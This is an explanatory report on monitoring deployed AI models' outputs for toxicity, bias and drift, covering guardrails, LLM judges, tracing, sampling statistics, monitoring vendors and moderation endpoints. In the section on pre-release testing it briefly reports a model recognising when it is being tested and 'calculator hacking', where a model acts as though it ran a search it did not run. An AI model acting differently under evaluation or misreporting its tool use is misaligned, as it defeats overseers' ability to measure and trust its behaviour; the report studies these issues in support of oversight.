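# Monitoring the outputs of deployed AI models for bias, toxicity and drift

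## What output monitoring is and why testing before release is not enough

Output monitoring means measuring what an AI model produces once people are using it, either continuously or on a sample of its answers. It applies to chatbots, writing tools, search assistants and any other product in which a model's output reaches a user. Both providers and deployers monitor outputs. A provider develops a model and supplies it, usually through an API, an interface that lets one program call another. A deployer builds that model into its own product or work, as a bank does when it runs its support chatbot on a model from OpenAI. Both look for mostly the same problems: abusive language, unequal treatment of different groups of people, and unintended changes in the model's behaviour over time.

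### The path of one answer

Customer service is a convenient setting for observing the process, because the questions are ordinary and a wrong answer has consequences for someone. *Path to high-quality LLM-based Dasher support automation* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes the chatbot that DoorDash, an American delivery company, runs for its couriers.

Suppose a DoorDash courier writes that the customer's address does not exist. The support system summarizes the problem, searches for similar past cases and retrieves the help articles that resolved them. It puts the articles into a prompt, and a large language model (LLM), a model trained to generate text, writes a reply. A guardrail, which is a check that can block, rewrite or retry an output before it reaches the user, then compares the reply with the wording of the articles. If they match closely, the system sends the reply. Otherwise,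 a second LLM checks whether the articles support the reply, whether it fits the conversation and whether it breaks company policy. If the reply fails, the system can try again or transfer the courier to a human agent. DoorDash first tried a more elaborate guardrail, but it was too slow and too expensive.

After a reply is sent, engineers can still examine its trace, the linked record of one request: the prompt, the retrieved documents, the model calls, any calls to other software tools, and the response. DoorDash's staff read thousands of chat transcripts to learn what tended to go wrong, then chose five aspects of quality, including whether the system had retrieved the right article and whether the answer was accurate. An LLM judge, a general language model prompted to grade another model's output, scored conversations on those aspects. A human team read a random subset and compared its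 own verdicts with the judge's.

### Live checks and later analysis

The guardrail and the judge may each be a model that reads another model's reply, but only the guardrail can stop a bad answer from reaching the courier. DoorDash credits its guardrail with cutting hallucinations (fluent statements with no basis in the source material) by 90% and potentially severe compliance problems by 99%, though it does not explain how it counted them.

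*How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works*, from Amazon's cloud business AWS, describes the usual sequence for a commercial product of this kind. The service checks the user's input. If the input breaks a rule, the service discards the model's work and sends the user a preset message. Otherwise, it checks the model's response and then passes it on unchanged, masks sensitive information in it, or replaces it with a preset message.

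Checking takes time, and most chatbots display text while the model is still producing it. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes a default setting that holds back each chunk of text until the scan finishes. The alternative is faster because it sends each chunk at once and scans it in the background, but a user may read something inappropriate before the service cuts off the rest. OpenAI's *Streaming vs Blocking* describes the same choice for the company's guardrail library.

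Later analysis cannot take an answer back, but it can measure faults across many replies, whereas a guardrail handles one reply at a time. With a month of records, an analyst can work out how often a fault occurs, which users encounter it and when it began. Because no user is waiting for the result, the analyst can also use slower models or human reviewers. Microsoft's documentation for its AI development platform, Foundry, lists the common forms: scoring a sample of live traffic, running a fixed test set on a schedule to detect drift, and sending alerts when outputs fall below a quality threshold or contain harmful content. Some tools can be used both in guardrails and in later analysis, including moderation endpoints such as OpenAI's, which take text or images and return scores for fixed categories of harm.

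The later analysis needs the guardrail's records because users see only the answers that the guardrail lets through. If an analyst studies only those answers and the guardrail works well, a model that has become much worse may look unchanged.

### Toxicity, bias and drift

Toxicity covers rude, hateful, threatening or otherwise abusive language, though its exact definition varies slightly between tools. For example, a support chatbot produces a toxic output if it answers a courier's complaint about pay by calling the courier lazy. A reviewer can often recognise toxicity from a single output, perhaps with the preceding message for context.

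Bias is a systematic difference, not justified by the task, in how a model treats or describes groups of people. Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke (2025), in *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms*, tested Rufus, Amazon's shopping chatbot, with prompts in different dialects of English. Rufus gave lower-quality responses to prompts in minoritised dialects, those whose speakers commonly face discrimination, and typing errors widened the gap. A shopper who received a poor answer could not have seen this pattern from that answer alone. Detecting bias therefore usually requires comparing many responses to equivalent questions, although a crude stereotype can show in a single reply.

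The comparison has to be fair, which is hard to achieve. Harvey and her colleagues examined a set of tweets used in earlier audits, each paired with a version that paid workers had rewritten from African American English into standard American English. In more than 10% of pairs, the original contained more swear words than the rewrite. If a model responds more harshly to the originals, the reason may be the dialect or the swearing.

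Drift is a change over time in a system's inputs, its outputs or the relation between them. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) recounts an experiment by Kirgis and colleagues, who tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same model name in the API. The balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations reversed between the tests. Neither test alone could have revealed this, because detecting drift requires comparing at least two periods, with the earlier one as the baseline.

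Monitoring for drift also requires knowing how much a model's answers vary without it. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) reports on several chatbots that scored the same political items twice a day in the weeks before the November 2026 US midterm elections. For every model, scores from consecutive days differed more than scores from two runs on the same day, by 0.08 to 0.20 points for the presidential actions. Some of this extra difference may come from the order of the items rather than drift, because the order changed from day to day while the two runs on each day used identical prompts.

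### Judging the checks themselves

Most monitoring tools give each output a score, such as a number from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to be abusive. The tool flags the output if the score is above a set threshold. To judge whether a flag is right, testers usually compare it with ground truth, which is a set of labels they accept as correct, mostly because human reviewers assigned them.

Precision is the share of flagged outputs that are truly harmful, and recall is the share of harmful outputs that the tool flags. Poor precision wastes reviewers' time and blocks good answers, while poor recall lets harmful outputs through. Raising the threshold for flagging generally raises precision but lowers recall. Precision also depends on the base rate, which is the share of all outputs that are harmful. When harmful outputs are very rare, most of a good classifier's flags can still be false alarms,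 because there are so many harmless outputs that it could wrongly flag.

*A simulation and evaluation flywheel to develop LLM chatbots at scale* (Warne, Gong and colleagues, 2026) describes how DoorDash tests and improves its LLM judge. Staff label a sample of conversations pass or fail by hand and run the judge on the same sample. They calculate the judge's precision and recall, read its stated reasons wherever its label differs from theirs, and revise its instructions. They repeat this process until both figures are high enough.

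### Why tests before release fall short

Many deployers do this scoring before launch, on test prompts. One problem is that test prompts differ from what users send. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a study from OpenAI, write that the usual tests cover too few kinds of use and lean towards difficult or adversarial prompts, and that models can sometimes tell they are being tested. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to sort records of its own activity, it labelled at least 98.9% of those from standard tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. It relied mostly on obvious formatting cues. The result does not show that the model behaved differently in tests, but it makes that possibility hard to dismiss.

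To address this, the researchers took real conversations with an earlier model and had the new model write the next response. Among misbehaviours whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5 after release, this method predicted the direction of change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for OpenAI's existing set of difficult prompts, on the categories that both methods covered. Better tests are therefore possible, but this one still made errors. The largest was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser tool as a calculator while acting as though it had run a search. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000, and the real rate was 35.2. The researchers attribute the error mainly to differences between the simulation and the live system, which engineers can reduce. But they discovered it only by running the same graders on live traffic after release.

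The best evidence for testing before release comes from DoorDash, where Warne and colleagues cut hallucinations by 90% in simulated conversations and the improvement carried over to real ones. Their simulator drew its scenarios from real customer transcripts, which probably helped, and here too monitoring after release confirmed the result. A good score on a generic benchmark gives less assurance. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study in which language models tuned to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice. Their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable models.

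Outputs also vary from run to run, because language models choose their words partly at random. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 harmful requests to four small open models under 20 combinations of random seed and temperature, the setting that controls how much randomness the model uses. For 18% to 28% of the requests, depending on the model, the model refused in some runs and complied fully or partly in others. Even at temperature zero, where the randomness should vanish, 5% to 12% of requests changed outcome, in part because the LLM used to judge the responses was itself inconsistent. Larger commercial models may be steadier, and ordinary users send few requests like these. Still, testing each prompt only once can miss failures that occur on other runs.

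AI systems also change after launch. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) points out that providers alter a model's weights (the numbers that training sets), its safety policies and the systems that run it without changing the address that deployers call. In *Generally Available*, a post on Microsoft's Foundry blog, skohlmeier (2026) adds that deployers edit their prompts and that the documents a system retrieves gradually go out of date. Microsoft has a commercial interest in this point because it sells monitoring, but the point is sound. The checks change too. AWS automatically updates the models behind its guardrails and advises customers to keep testing them. A jump in blocked answers may therefore reflect a worse model, different users or a new version of the guardrail.

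A company that releases changes based on test scores alone may not notice if those scores become worse at predicting real outcomes. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) imagines a support chatbot whose owner releases any change that scores well with an automated judge. At first, higher scores go with more resolved customer problems. If that link later weakens, the owner can't tell, because it no longer measures real outcomes for these changes. The paper proposes putting a random fraction of them through a live experiment anyway.

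Testing before release is still necessary, because monitoring finds a fault only after someone has encountered it. A fault that occurs once in ten million conversations will also probably not appear in a sample of one million. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) sensibly assigns the failures developers already know about to tests before release and new ones to monitoring. If a team runs the same checks before and after release, it can see when live results differ from test results.

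### What NIST found

The broadest survey of the field is *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in March 2026 as NIST AI 800-4. It draws on three workshops that NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation held in April and May 2025, with about 200 outside experts and specialists from more than ten federal agencies, and on a staff review of 87 papers. It reports wide agreement that monitoring after release is necessary, but finds that best practices, validated methods and even common terms are still at an early stage.

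The report sorts monitoring into six categories. Drift belongs under functionality. Toxicity and bias have no category of their own, so the right-hand column below places them according to NIST's definitions.

| NIST category | What it asks | Where output monitoring touches it |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Drift, baselines, thresholds and ground truth |
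| Operational | Is the service consistent across its infrastructure? | Only the logs that monitoring relies on |
| Human factors | Are the outputs of high quality, and is the system transparent to people? | Quality and tone of answers, including toxicity |
| Security | Can the system withstand attack and misuse? | Harmful outputs that users provoke on purpose |
| Compliance | Does the system follow laws, standards and guidelines? | Breaches of usage policies, and legal duties to monitor |
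| Large-scale impacts | Does the system promote human flourishing? | Harm that falls more heavily on some groups |

Rao and colleagues collected opinions and did not measure how many organisations face each difficulty. They worked from notes rather than recordings, and their literature search stopped in June 2025. But the report does record where practitioners run into difficulty, and two of the barriers it lists under functionality are directly relevant to output monitoring.

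One difficulty is the lack of ground truth. Labels for live outputs often arrive late, are expensive or never exist, and without them a team may see that a chatbot's answers have changed but be unable to say whether they have become worse. The other is detecting drift and declining performance. One participant asked how to tell when a model has become stale. Another asked how acting quickly on monitoring results affects the measurement of drift, since every correction also changes the behaviour the team is tracking.

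## Recording outputs: traces, sampling and observability platforms

An analyst can only study what somebody recorded at the time. A chatbot's reply is easy to store but shows little about why the model wrote it, and much of the other evidence soon disappears as models, instructions and help articles change.

### What to record with each output

The table lists the fields a deployer would usually want to record along with the prompt and the reply. The system prompt is the set of instructions a deployer places before every conversation.

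| Field | What an analyst cannot do without it |
|---|---|
| Model version | Separate a change of model from a change in what users ask |
| System prompt version | Trace a change in tone to an edit of the instructions |
| Language | Find a fault that affects only Spanish speakers |
| Product area | Tell a problem with refunds from a problem with deliveries |
| Retrieved text | Decide whether the model invented a claim or copied it from an outdated article |
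| Tool calls and their results | Check whether the model ran the search it described |
| User feedback | Compare automated scores with what users thought |

A team can fill some gaps in its records later. Software can usually detect the language of a stored reply, and a release history may show which system prompt was live on a given day. But if nobody saved the result of a tool call, the team probably can't recover it.

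A missing field can also produce a false alarm. Suppose a classifier flags 0.2% of a chatbot's English replies and 1% of its Spanish ones, and the Spanish share of traffic grows from 5% to 20%. The overall rate rises from 0.24% to 0.36%, a 50% increase, although the chatbot behaves as before in both languages. An analyst can see this if the logs record the language of each reply, but otherwise may spend a week looking for a fault in the model.

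Feedback needs an identifier that links it to the reply, because a user may click "unhelpful" minutes later or complain by email the next day. The record should also include the guardrail's result and the original wording of any reply it blocked or rewrote.

### Traces and the OpenTelemetry conventions

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that defines common formats for the records that software produces. A trace consists of spans, each of which describes one operation with a start and an end. OpenTelemetry's *Traces* gives an example in which a span called "hello" has two child spans, one for greetings and one for salutations. All three share a trace ID. Each child also carries the ID of "hello" as its parent ID, and "hello" is the root because it has no parent.

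A courier's question to a support chatbot might produce a root span for the whole request, with child spans for the article search, the model call and the guardrail check. The services pass the trace ID along, so software can reassemble the request even if its parts ran on different machines.

Each span also has a status, which is "Error" if the operation failed and normally stays at its default, "Unset", if it finished without trouble. An abusive reply therefore normally gets the same status as a harmless one if the operation succeeds. Engineers who habitually keep only traces with errors will discard most of the evidence needed for output monitoring.

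OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* sets out draft standard field names for recording calls to language models. Only the type of operation and the provider's name are compulsory for every call. Other fields hold the temperature, the length of the prompt and reply, the conversation's identifier and the reason the model stopped writing. Separate fields record the model the deployer requested and the model that answered, because a request for "gpt-4" may go to a dated version such as "gpt-4-0613". The second field depends on the name the provider returns, so it may not identify the exact version.

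The draft's fields for a model call don't cover the system prompt version, the user's language or the product area, so deployers have to add their own. For retrieved documents, it recommends recording at least an identifier and a relevance score, which aren't enough to recover the original wording if someone later edits the document.

By default, the OpenTelemetry conventions leave out the prompt and the reply, because this text is bulky and often sensitive. A team that installs the standard recording code without changing it will learn how fast its chatbot is and how many tokens (the word fragments that models process) it uses, but will have no outputs to score. To keep the outputs, the team can write the text into the spans, which suits test environments, or put it in separate storage and record only a reference. OpenTelemetry recommends separate storage for live systems with heavy traffic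 or sensitive data.

The field names may still change. OpenTelemetry's *Moved* records that the project has moved them to a separate repository, and Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, dates the move to June 2026. On 21 August the conventions were still labelled "Development" and had no official release. Wang's advice to test the exact fields a system emits after each update is sensible, though Wang writes for TrueFoundry, which sells a gateway for AI traffic and so has a product to promote. The draft also has a standard record for evaluation results, with a score, a label and an explanation, so a toxicity score can stay attached to its reply. OpenTelemetry only carries the score, so another tool has to produce it.

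### Scoring everything or scoring a sample

How much to score usually depends on cost. A search for forbidden words costs almost nothing per reply, while an LLM judge adds another model call. Pydantic, which makes Python tools for developers, suggests running cheap checks on everything and expensive judges on a fraction of traffic. Arize, one of the main monitoring vendors, says LLM judges in live products commonly score 1–10% of traffic. It recommends scoring everything if traffic is low, if the check is ordinary code, or if the check is for rare failures, most of which a sample would miss.

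The precision of an estimate depends mainly on the number of outputs scored, not their share of traffic, so a sampling percentage is a rough guide at best. Sampling 1% of ten million daily replies yields 100,000, which is plenty for most purposes, but sampling 10% of 500 yields only 50.

Teams must also decide which traces to store, and mistakes there are harder to undo. OpenTelemetry's *Sampling* distinguishes two methods. In head sampling, the system decides at the start of a request whether to keep its trace, typically by a rule that retains a fixed share such as 5%. This is simple and uses few resources, but the decision can't depend on whether the reply is abusive, because the reply doesn't exist yet. In tail sampling, the system decides once the trace is complete, so it can keep every trace in which, say, a guardrail fired. It has to hold a lot of data until then, which can take dozens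 or even hundreds of machines in large services.

Many smaller services can store every trace and sample only for scoring. OpenTelemetry suggests considering sampling at about 1,000 traces per second or more, which is 86 million a day, and few support chatbots produce nearly that many. If a customer complains about a reply from last week, a team that stored every trace can find it, while a team that stored a random 5% would have a one in twenty chance of having it.

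### How many outputs are enough

Suppose one output in 10,000 is abusive, and a team wants a 95% chance of seeing at least one. The chance that a randomly chosen output is acceptable is 0.9999, so the chance that n of them are all acceptable is 0.9999^n. The team needs this to fall to 0.05:

0.9999^n = 0.05

n = ln(0.05) / ln(0.9999) ≈ 29,956

So the team needs about 30,000 outputs. A sample of 10,000 has only a 63% chance of containing a one-in-10,000 event. A service with 50,000 replies a day reaches 30,000 in under 15 hours if it scores every reply, and in 30 days if it scores 2% of them.

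A team that scores n outputs and finds no problems can use the same equation to find the highest rate p that is still plausible at 95% confidence, by solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Since ln(0.05) is about −3, p is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. Finding no abusive replies among 5,000 is therefore compatible with a true rate of up to 6 in 10,000, or 600 abusive replies a day on a service that sends a million.

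Seeing an event is also much easier than measuring its rate. If the team finds three abusive replies in its 30,000, its best estimate is 1 in 10,000, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2 to 2.9 in 10,000. With an interval that wide, the team could not tell whether the rate had doubled since last month.

These calculations hold only if the scoring tool recognises every abusive reply. If its recall is 60%, the team needs 50,000 outputs instead of 30,000, and the upper bound after finding no abusive replies grows from 3/n to 5/n. The outputs must also be independent, but replies within one conversation tend to go wrong together, so 3,000 conversations of ten replies each contain less information than 30,000 replies from separate conversations.

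### Random, stratified and risk-weighted samples

In a simple random sample, every output has the same chance of selection, and the share of harmful outputs in the sample directly estimates the share in all traffic. Its weakness is small groups. If a chatbot sends 100,000 replies a day and 1,000 of them are in Portuguese, a random sample of 1,000 will contain about ten Portuguese replies. Even if all ten are fine, the true fault rate in Portuguese could be as high as 26%. (The 3/n shortcut gives 30% here, because it is less accurate for very small samples.)

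Stratified sampling fixes this by dividing the outputs into groups and drawing a set number from each. With no faults in 200 Portuguese replies, the upper bound drops to 1.5%. The language must be available when the sampler selects outputs, which is one reason OpenTelemetry recommends attaching such details when a span begins rather than later.

Risk-weighted sampling concentrates on the outputs most likely to be harmful. This makes good use of reviewers' time, but the raw results no longer represent overall traffic. Suppose a lightweight classifier marks 2,000 of a day's 100,000 replies as high risk, and reviewers read half of those and 1% of the rest. High-risk replies then make up about half of the reviewed sample but only 2% of the traffic.

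| Group | Replies | Reviewed | Harmful replies found | Weight | Estimated harmful replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | 2,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 2 | 200 |
| The rest | 98,000 | 980 | 2 | 100 | 200 |
| Total | 100,000 | 1,980 | 102 | | 400 |

Dividing the 102 harmful replies by the 1,980 reviewed gives a rate of 5.2%, which is far too high because high-risk replies were sampled more often. The correct method weights each reviewed reply by one divided by its chance of selection. A high-risk reply had a 1 in 2 chance, so it counts as two replies, while each of the others counts as 100. The weighted total is 400 harmful replies in 100,000, or 0.4%.

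Unweighted rates are also unreliable for tracking trends, because they change when the sampling changes. If the team read all 2,000 high-risk replies, it would expect to find about 202 harmful replies among the 2,980 it read, and the unweighted rate would rise to 6.8% even though the model had not changed.

The example also shows the danger of concentrating review on high-scoring replies. Half of the estimated harmful replies are in the group that the classifier scored as low-risk, but reviewers found only two there. The 95% confidence interval for that group runs from roughly 24 to 720 harmful replies, so the team would learn more about the overall rate by moving some reviewers to it. If the team reviewed no replies from that group, weighting could not correct for the harmful ones it missed. The team should also store each reply's probability of selection in the trace, because the weights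 are hard to reconstruct after the sampling rules change.

### Privacy: redaction, retention and profiles

People type names, addresses, medical complaints and occasionally passwords into chatbots. Storing every trace simplifies the calculations but would make a data leak worse. Wang advises companies to decide where they may capture text, what software will filter out, how long they will keep the text and who can read it before they start recording. If they store the text separately from the rest of the trace, an engineer investigating slow replies can see the timings without reading anyone's conversation.

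Redaction removes personal details from a record. Typically, software finds phone numbers and card numbers by their format, finds names with a trained model, and replaces both with placeholders. Redaction is safest before the text leaves the deployer's own application. The OpenTelemetry conventions allow for a hook, which is deployer code that can alter messages before the system stores them. Redaction is imperfect, because a sentence such as "I'm the only dentist in the village" identifies someone without naming them. It can also remove evidence of bias. If a chatbot is ruder to people with certain surnames, reviewers cannot see that pattern in a log without surnames.

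Retention involves a similar compromise. A company might delete conversations after 30 days but keep their scores, languages and model versions for two years. It could still chart its toxicity rate over those two years, but it could not rescore last year's replies with a better classifier. It therefore could not tell whether a long-term change came from the model or from the old classifier's mistakes. Keeping a small, redacted random sample of conversations for longer would partly solve this problem.

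A more radical approach is to keep statistics and discard the text. This is the idea behind whylogs, an open-source library from the American company WhyLabs. It reads a batch of data and produces a profile that records how many values there were, how many were missing, roughly how many were distinct, and how the numerical ones were distributed. Text must first be converted to numbers, which a companion library, LangKit, does by scoring prompts and responses for properties such as toxicity, sentiment and readability. A deployer can run both libraries on its own machines and send only the profiles elsewhere. Profiles are small, and software can merge 24 hourly ones into a daily one.

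Suppose the 95th percentile of a chatbot's toxicity scores was 0.08 on Monday and 0.21 on Tuesday. The profiles show the change without exposing any conversations, but nobody can use them to read Tuesday's worst replies. Analysts can compare Spanish with English only if the deployer made a separate profile for each language beforehand. A handful of abusive replies among 50,000 would leave the 95th percentile unchanged, although the day's maximum score might jump. Profiles can also contain personal data, because whylogs can list the most frequent values in a text column, and these may include somebody's name. Profiles work well as an inexpensive long-term record of broad changes, but most teams would also want to store the real text, at least briefly.

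### Arize, Fiddler and WhyLabs

An observability platform collects records of a live AI system, scores them, charts the results and raises alerts. Arize, Fiddler and WhyLabs built three of the better-known ones.

Arize AX is a commercial platform that takes in traces. Arize's *Run online evals on traces* describes how a user builds an evaluator, which may be an LLM judge or ordinary code, and attaches it to a task that sets which records to score, what share of them and when. The evaluator can grade a single span, a whole trace or a full conversation. In one of Arize's examples, a team wants to judge the tone of conversations involving a financial agent. One filter selects those conversations, and another sends the judge only the messages between user and chatbot, so that the team doesn't also pay for it to read every internal search and model call.

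Arize recommends trying an evaluator on old traces first, in case it marks everything as correct. An evaluator can easily go wrong. In Arize's own sample code for online evaluation, the prompt asks for "positive" or "negative", but the code lists the possible answers as "correct" and "incorrect". Once the scores look right, the user can switch to continuous scoring. Arize's *Continuously Monitor* explains that monitors then send alerts when quality, delay or cost crosses a threshold. Arize's *List monitors* includes separate types for drift and data quality.

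Phoenix is Arize's free platform, which users can run on a laptop or their own servers. Its Elastic License 2.0 restricts selling it as a hosted service, so competitors call it "source-available", while Arize calls it fully open source. The restriction doesn't affect a company that uses Phoenix to monitor its own chatbot.

Fiddler evaluates AI agents before launch, traces their decisions afterwards, flags drifting behaviour and invented answers, and keeps records for auditors, according to Otto (2026) in *CrowdStrike moves to acquire Fiddler and Dreadnode*. It also sells a family of small models, Centor, that filter malicious prompts and block harmful outputs in real time. CBINEWS's *CrowdStrike收购两家AI安全初创，据报耗资4.95亿美元* (2026), a Chinese trade report, gives the company's own figure of less than 80 milliseconds of added delay per request.

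WhyLabs built its hosted platform around whylogs profiles. Customers uploaded profiles on a schedule, and the platform compared each new one with a baseline and sent an alert if they differed too much. The main difference between the three platforms is that an investigator using Arize or Fiddler can trace an alert to the reply that caused it, provided that the deployer recorded the text, while an investigator with only profiles can see just the statistics. Fiddler also puts more emphasis on blocking than Arize AX, which does most of its work after the reply has gone out. All three collect, score and alert, and their handling of raw text probably matters more to a team choosing between them than the number of features.

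Two open-source projects, Langfuse and MLflow, offer many of the same features. Langfuse lets users write rules that select incoming records, set a sampling rate and apply evaluators, and its core code is under the permissive MIT licence. The non-profit Linux Foundation backs MLflow, and MLflow's *Open Source Arize Phoenix Alternative?* presents not being controlled by a single company as an advantage over Phoenix. Both projects compete with Arize, so their comparisons deserve some caution, but the argument about control has become stronger since early 2025.

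### Changes of ownership and exportable data

On 23 January 2025, WhyLabs released its platform's code under the Apache 2 licence and announced that the hosted service would end for existing customers 45 days later, on 9 March. Customers could run the software themselves, but WhyLabs accepted no outside contributions or feature requests and told users to fix bugs on their own. Anyone building the platform also had to buy a licence for Highcharts, the commercial software that draws some of its graphs. Only enterprise customers with an active subscription could request an export of their data.

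The other companies found buyers. In August 2026 Dynatrace, which sells monitoring software for ordinary IT systems, agreed to buy Arize for $915 million. Whiting (2026), in *Dynatrace Boosts Its AI Observability Portfolio With Arize Acquisition*, puts the cash portion at about $815 million, with the rest in equity awards for Arize's staff. Daws (2026), in *Dynatrace completes Arize acquisition for AI observability*, reported on 2 October that the deal had closed.

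In September, Harvey, which makes AI tools for lawyers, bought Guardrails AI, the company behind a widely used library for checking outputs (Stanciuc, 2026, *Harvey closes a $550M round at a $15.6bn valuation*).

The security company CrowdStrike announced on 2 November that it would buy Fiddler for a reported $400 million and turn it into a product called Falcon Observe. Otto reports that CrowdStrike expects to complete the purchase in the last quarter of its 2027 financial year, which ends in January 2027. As of early December, there was no report that the purchase had closed.

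Within two years, all four companies had either closed their hosted service or agreed to a sale. An acquisition need not harm customers, and a large owner may keep a product going for longer than a start-up could, but a deployer should still assume that it may have to move. The recording code is easy to move. Arize's *Why Phoenix?* notes that code written for Phoenix also works with dozens of other platforms because it uses OpenTelemetry. Test datasets, prompts and evaluators take more work, and Langfuse's guide for people leaving Phoenix tells them to recreate these but keep their recording code.

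It is safest to send traces to storage that the deployer controls and give the platform a copy. The deployer should also regularly export the scores, the version of the evaluator that produced each one, the judges' instructions, the human labels, the alert thresholds and the sampling weights. Without these, the deployer can't reliably compare scores from before and after a change of supplier, because a toxicity score of 0.3 from one tool may not mean the same as 0.3 from another. If the old service is still running, the team can measure the difference by scoring the same few thousand replies with both tools, which WhyLabs' customers had six weeks to do.

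## Using hosted moderation endpoints and safety settings

Many teams get their first toxicity scores from a classifier that another company trains and runs. A moderation endpoint can score any text, whichever model wrote it. Safety settings work only within a model provider's own service, where they control how readily the provider blocks its models' answers. A team can add either with a few lines of code, but it has to accept the provider's definition of harm.

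### One call to OpenAI's moderation endpoint

OpenAI's moderation endpoint is free within rate limits. According to OpenAI's *Moderation*, a developer sends the name of the moderation model, usually "omni-moderation-latest", along with the text or image to check. The model accepts images of up to 20 MB but no audio. It scores each input in thirteen categories, six of them broad and seven narrower versions of those six.

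| Broad category | What it covers | Narrower categories | Works on images? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | Harassing language towards anyone | Threatening | No |
| Hate | Hatred based on race, gender, religion or a similar trait | Threatening | No |
| Illicit | Advice on illicit acts, such as shoplifting | Violent | No |
| Self-harm | Promoting or depicting self-harm | Intent, instructions | Yes, all three |
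| Sexual | Content meant to arouse, or promoting sexual services | Minors | Broad category only |
| Violence | Depictions of death, violence or injury | Graphic | Yes, both |

OpenAI's hate category applies only to protected groups. OpenAI classes hateful remarks about chess players as harassment, and would presumably do the same with a support chatbot's remark that a courier was lazy.

The endpoint returns a score between 0 and 1 and a yes-or-no verdict for each category, plus a single flag for the whole input. In OpenAI's example, a frame from a war film scores 0.86 for violence, with a verdict of yes, and 0.38 for graphic violence, with a verdict of no. The overall flag is true.

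The score is the model's confidence that the content belongs in the category, so a high score does not mean the content is especially harmful. OpenAI chose the cut-offs for the verdicts and does not list them in its guide. The flag is a convenient first filter, but the scores are more useful for monitoring because a deployer can choose its own cut-offs and see changes in scores below them. If a chatbot's average harassment score rose from 0.01 to 0.04 after an edit to the system prompt, the endpoint might not flag any replies, but somebody should still read the highest-scoring ones.

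OpenAI says a picture sent without text scores 0 in the seven text-only categories, yet the war film frame has a harassment score of about 0.001. A separate field lists the kinds of input behind each score, and in this example it is empty for harassment. An analyst should leave scores out of any average when this field is empty.

OpenAI plans to keep upgrading the model behind the endpoint, and warns that customers who rely on the scores may have to recalibrate their cut-offs. The example result identifies the model only as "omni-moderation-latest", so a log of such results would not show when an upgrade happened. Teams can watch for changes by sending the same few hundred old replies to the endpoint every week. Because the replies stay the same, a lasting shift in their scores must come from the classifier.

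### Scores that arrive with the reply

Deployers that use OpenAI's language models no longer need a separate call for moderation. They can add a moderation setting to the request that generates the reply, and the API returns the reply with two sets of results, one for the input and one for the output. OpenAI stresses that the model still generates normally. A flagged reply can therefore reach the user unless the deployer's own code checks the results first.

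The API sends moderation scores only after the model has finished its reply, so they arrive too late to screen text that a product displays as the model writes it. They are still good enough for later analysis. The moderation step can also fail and return an error instead of scores. If a program records that error as "not flagged", a classifier outage will look like a drop in harmful outputs. For agents, the scores cover tool-call arguments and tool results that appear in the conversation, but not the tools' names or descriptions.

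OpenAI warns that a refusal can trigger a flag if it discusses harmful content. The classifier detects harmful subject matter, so a reply such as "I can't help you make a pipe bomb" can be flagged because it mentions a bomb. A kind reply to a suicidal user may also score highly, since it probably has to mention suicide.

Flagged refusals can badly distort a trend. Suppose 200 people ask a chatbot about weapons on Monday and, after a news story, 1,000 do so on Tuesday. The chatbot correctly refuses every request, and the classifier flags one refusal in ten. The number of flagged replies rises from 20 to 100, although the chatbot's behavior has not changed.

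Scoring both the question and the reply makes flags easier to interpret. A flagged reply to an innocent question is the most worrying combination, because the user did nothing to provoke it. If the classifier flags both, the chatbot may have refused or complied. The scores don't show which, so a person or a second model has to check the reply. OpenAI advises treating the scores as signals, not as automatic decisions to block.

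Some categories make more sense for one side of the conversation. For example, "self-harm intent" covers speakers who say they are harming themselves or plan to, which may reveal an emergency in a user's message but would be strange in a chatbot's reply outside role-play or fiction.

### How OpenAI trained and tested the classifier

OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) describes the training data as a mixture of public text, material from partners, and material that users, trainers and researchers supplied or generated. OpenAI built the dataset in repeated rounds. It took real traffic from its own services, removed identifying details and used active learning, in which software picks the examples likely to improve the classifier most, often those it classifies with the least confidence. Experts then labelled these examples. Harmful text is rare, so a random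 sample would have given them very little of it to label. OpenAI also generated synthetic examples where it needed more.

OpenAI reports the results as the area under the precision-recall curve, which averages a classifier's precision over all levels of recall as the threshold changes. A perfect classifier scores 1, and random guessing scores about the share of harmful examples in the test set.

| Broad category | Result | Narrower categories |
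|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 0.950 | Minors 0.872 |
| Violence | 0.875 | Graphic 0.822 |
| Self-harm | 0.841 | Intent 0.826, instructions 0.673 |
| Harassment | 0.832 | Threatening 0.637 |
| Hate | 0.790 | Threatening 0.711 |
| Illicit | 0.747 | Violent 0.725 |

The narrower categories mostly describe the more serious harms, and each scored below the broad category it belongs to. This may be partly because the test set contained fewer examples of them, which tends to lower this measure even for an equally good classifier. OpenAI does not give the share of harmful examples in each category, so readers cannot tell how much of the gap between 0.637 and 0.950 comes from the classifier and how much from the test.

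A deployer can also learn little from the figures about how many of its own flags will be correct, because they summarise results across all possible thresholds rather than at the cut-offs OpenAI uses. Harmful replies are also probably much rarer in a support chatbot's traffic than in a test set. The figures cover only text, although six of the categories also apply to images.

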